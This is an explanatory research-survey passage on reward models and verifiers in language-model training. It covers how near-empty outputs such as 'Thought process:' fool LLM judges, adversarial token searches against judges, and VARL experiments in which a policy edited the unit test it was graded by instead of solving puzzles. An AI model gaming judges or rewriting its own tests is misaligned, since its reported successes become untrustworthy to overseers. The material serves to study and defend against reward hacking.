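A policy can hack a judge even when the judge has a correct reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each output agreed with a reference answer. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", but the judge kept accepting them even though they contained no answer.

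The researchers then tried ten such outputs, including a colon and a single blank space, on questions from five datasets, and every acceptance was an error.

| Judge | Average share accepted | Worst combination of output and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
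| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, the researchers' own verifier | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The worst case, shown in the last column, matters more than the average because training pushes the policy toward it. If a judge accepts a blank answer 87% of the time, a policy that solves 60% of the problems can raise its reward by leaving every answer blank.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to an existing set of 160,000 labelled judgements. Each new example contained only the opening sentence of a solution and was labelled as wrong. A model trained on the combined set, Master-RM-7B, rejected nearly all the empty answers and agreed with people about as well as the version trained without the additions.

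Other remedies were less dependable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote of five lowered Qwen2.5-72B's error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the larger judge cut its error rate on school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge that sees the question solves it, then compares its own answer with the reference instead of the policy's. On general reasoning, however, hiding the question lowered the error rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and some answers make no sense without their question.

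Later attacks show that blocking known phrases isn't enough. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a search for tokens that a judge is especially vulnerable to. The tokens it found raised the false acceptance rate above 90% in 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations. Gupta and Joshi treat this as an upper bound, because more realistic additions to an answer succeeded 27.5% to 58% of the time with Llama-based judges and at most 23% with Qwen- or Gemma-based ones. Polling several judges offers limited protection because they make similar mistakes, and nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

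Simple patterns fooled text-writing verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases but had little effect on verifiers that return only a label or score. POLAR also returns a score directly, which makes it a good candidate for the same test. Greater robustness to false answers can also mean rejecting more correct ones. One reward model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

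*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking the verifier before training starts. Developers generate many outputs that the verifier might wrongly accept, then compare its decisions with those of a stricter verifier. Any output that only the original verifier accepts is a possible exploit. Passing the test shows only that none of the tested outputs exploited the verifier, and the policy may later find others that do.

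### Whether training can beat the target

A reward could be immune to every such trick and still limit what the policy learns. If the reward measures closeness to the target, the target should receive the highest possible reward. A policy that behaves better than the target also behaves differently from it, so it should receive less, and training would at best produce a copy of the target.

This argument holds exactly for some rewards. With the log ratio that Dou and colleagues start from, the best policy exactly matches the target. If the target answers a question correctly 90% of the time, a policy that is always correct scores 0.105β lower than one that, like the target, is wrong 10% of the time. On-policy distillation and a perfect, constantly retrained discriminator impose the same limit.

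POLAR's pre-training score imposes no such limit. As in the two-policy example, it can push a policy past the target, until the policy always gives the target's usual answer. But this improvement is limited. Suppose the target is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where it usually makes the same mistake. Its overall accuracy is 78%. A policy that always gives the target's most common answer is right on 80% of the questions. It avoids the target's occasional slips but always fails on the hard questions, including those the target sometimes got right.

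It is less clear whether the target earns the highest reward after the ranking round. That round trains POLAR on human preferences, so it could in principle learn to score an excellent output above a mediocre reference. But the reference in each training example is the best of three outputs, so POLAR is never trained on a candidate that people ranked above its reference, and the loss doesn't determine how to score one. Developers could test this by giving POLAR a weak reference and comparing its scores for a copy of that reference and a clearly better answer. The training results don't answer the question either, because they compare policies trained with different reward models to each other, not to the four models that wrote the references.

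The other premise, that the reward measures closeness to the target, depends on what the scorer compares. If it checks a bear story only for the beach, the seal and the return home, a story can earn full marks and be far better written than the reference. Such a reward permits better writing but doesn't encourage it. A scorer can encourage it if one of its features has no natural maximum, such as length. The best policy that Wiliński and colleagues trained moved away from its demonstrations mostly by writing longer answers. A policy that is free to surpass its target can also hack the reward.

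### Adding a check for correctness

A more direct way past the limit is to measure correctness separately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested this with a method called VARL. It retrains a discriminator alongside the policy, but the discriminator's score counts only if the output passes a check:

r(x, y) = D(φ(y), x) if y passes, and 0 otherwise

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an output is a demonstration, and φ selects the part of the output the discriminator receives, such as the final code without the reasoning. The average reward is the share of outputs that pass multiplied by the average D of those outputs. With a perfect discriminator, that average D reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the passing outputs match the demonstrations. A policy that passes 60% of the time with a perfect match earns 0.30, while one that passes 90%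 of the time with an average D of 0.4 earns 0.36, so resemblance to the demonstrations no longer limits how often the policy can pass.

The researchers used D instead of the log ratio because the log ratio averages zero or less over the policy's outputs. If they had multiplied the log ratio by the pass rate, an imperfect imitator would have been penalised for passing more often.

They ran three experiments:

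| Task | Measure | Before | After VARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python programs | Fixes that pass all tests | 50% | 65% |
| Writing stories | Wins against human stories | 2% | 22% |
| Arithmetic puzzles with a flawed check | Puzzles truly solved | 20% | 60% |

For bug fixing, Qwen2.5-7B trained on 22,000 faulty programs, each with a human-written fix. Reinforcement learning on the tests alone reached accuracy similar to VARL's, but the policy learned to rewrite whole programs despite instructions in its prompt not to. VARL's edits were about as small as the human ones.

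Damani and colleagues also trained a policy on the discriminator's score alone. The policy learned to make small edits, but its accuracy did not improve. A discriminator can easily recognise a small edit, but it would have to be a verifier to tell a working fix from a broken one. This is the clearest evidence in the three experiments that a policy rewarded for resemblance can learn what human fixes look like without learning to make fixes that work.

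Stories have no correct answer, so a language model judge replaced the correctness check. An output passed if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred it to a human story for the same prompt, and GPT-5.5 judged the final results. The policy trained on the judge alone won slightly more comparisons than the one trained with VARL, but its range narrowed. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mix.

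VARL's discriminator took short summaries of each story's plot, style and tone as input. When given the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated widely during training. As with PARED, the choice of features determined what the policy could exploit.

The puzzle experiment tested reward hacking. The policy had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return one file with its solution and another with the test unchanged. The reward came from running the returned test, so the policy could pass by editing it. With that reward alone, the policy soon stopped doing arithmetic and rewrote the test. A KL penalty didn't prevent this. The policy hacked the test more than 96% of the time at all three penalty strengths tried, including zero. An edited test reuses most of the original text, so the policy can produce it while staying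 close to the initial policy token by token.

With VARL, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. Once many of the policy's outputs contained edited tests, the discriminator could identify them as the policy's and score them low. Accuracy came close to that of a policy trained with a test it couldn't edit. When the researchers added the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them, a hacked output still earned the full reward for passing, and the results were much worse.

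These experiments show that a policy can learn more with a correctness check than from resemblance alone. They don't show a policy surpassing its target, although the paper's introduction mentions superhuman performance. The stories lost most of their comparisons with human ones, and the bug-fixing policy failed on about a third of the programs for which a human had written a fix. The method also needs a check and thousands of demonstrations. Adversarial training remained unstable enough to require several safeguards, such as pausing the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy reached 80%.

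A developer could combine POLAR with a verifier in the same way, but would first need to map its scores to positive numbers. Nearly all its published scores are negative, so multiplying the raw scores could give a correct answer −6.48 and a wrong one zero. The mapping would also have to preserve useful differences between correct answers. A plain sigmoid would turn −6.48 into 0.0015, which is barely above the zero a wrong answer earns.

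### What a policy inherits

A policy trained on references can pick up the target's false beliefs, stock phrases and blind spots along with its skills. How much of a fault survives depends on how common it is and on the type of reward. Suppose three of the four models that write POLAR's references share a bad habit, and a frozen scorer gives an output one extra point when the output and the reference both show the habit or both avoid it. Showing the habit then earns 0.75 points on average, and avoiding it earns 0.25. With a weak KL penalty, the policy learns to show the habit almost every time. If only one of the four models had the habit, the policy would lose it. With a perfect, constantly retrained discriminator, the policy would instead show the habit 75% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second.

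About 10% of the demonstrations in VARL's puzzle experiment hacked the reward by editing the test. In theory, a policy trained against a perfect discriminator would match the demonstrations and hack about as often, but the trained policy did so only about 1% of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether a fault found in most of the demonstrations would also become rare, and the discriminator would give the policy no incentive to drop it.

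Preference training can exaggerate the majority's taste in much the same way. If 60% of labellers prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers, the Bradley–Terry model gives the longer one a reward 0.41 higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 58. The ominous stories in Damani and colleagues' experiment may be an example, though a language model took the place of the labellers.

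People can inspect references, so a developer who notices a false claim or an irritating phrase can correct the references and run the training again with the same reward model. Labellers' biases are harder to find in a reward model's weights, and removing them usually requires new labels and more training. But a reference is limited to what its author managed to produce. Labellers can often recognise an answer that is better than any they could write, and an absolute reward model trained on their judgements can reward the policy for such answers.

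POLAR can pick up faults both from its references and from the round in which people ranked outputs. Rewriting the references would not remove the influence of those people's tastes.
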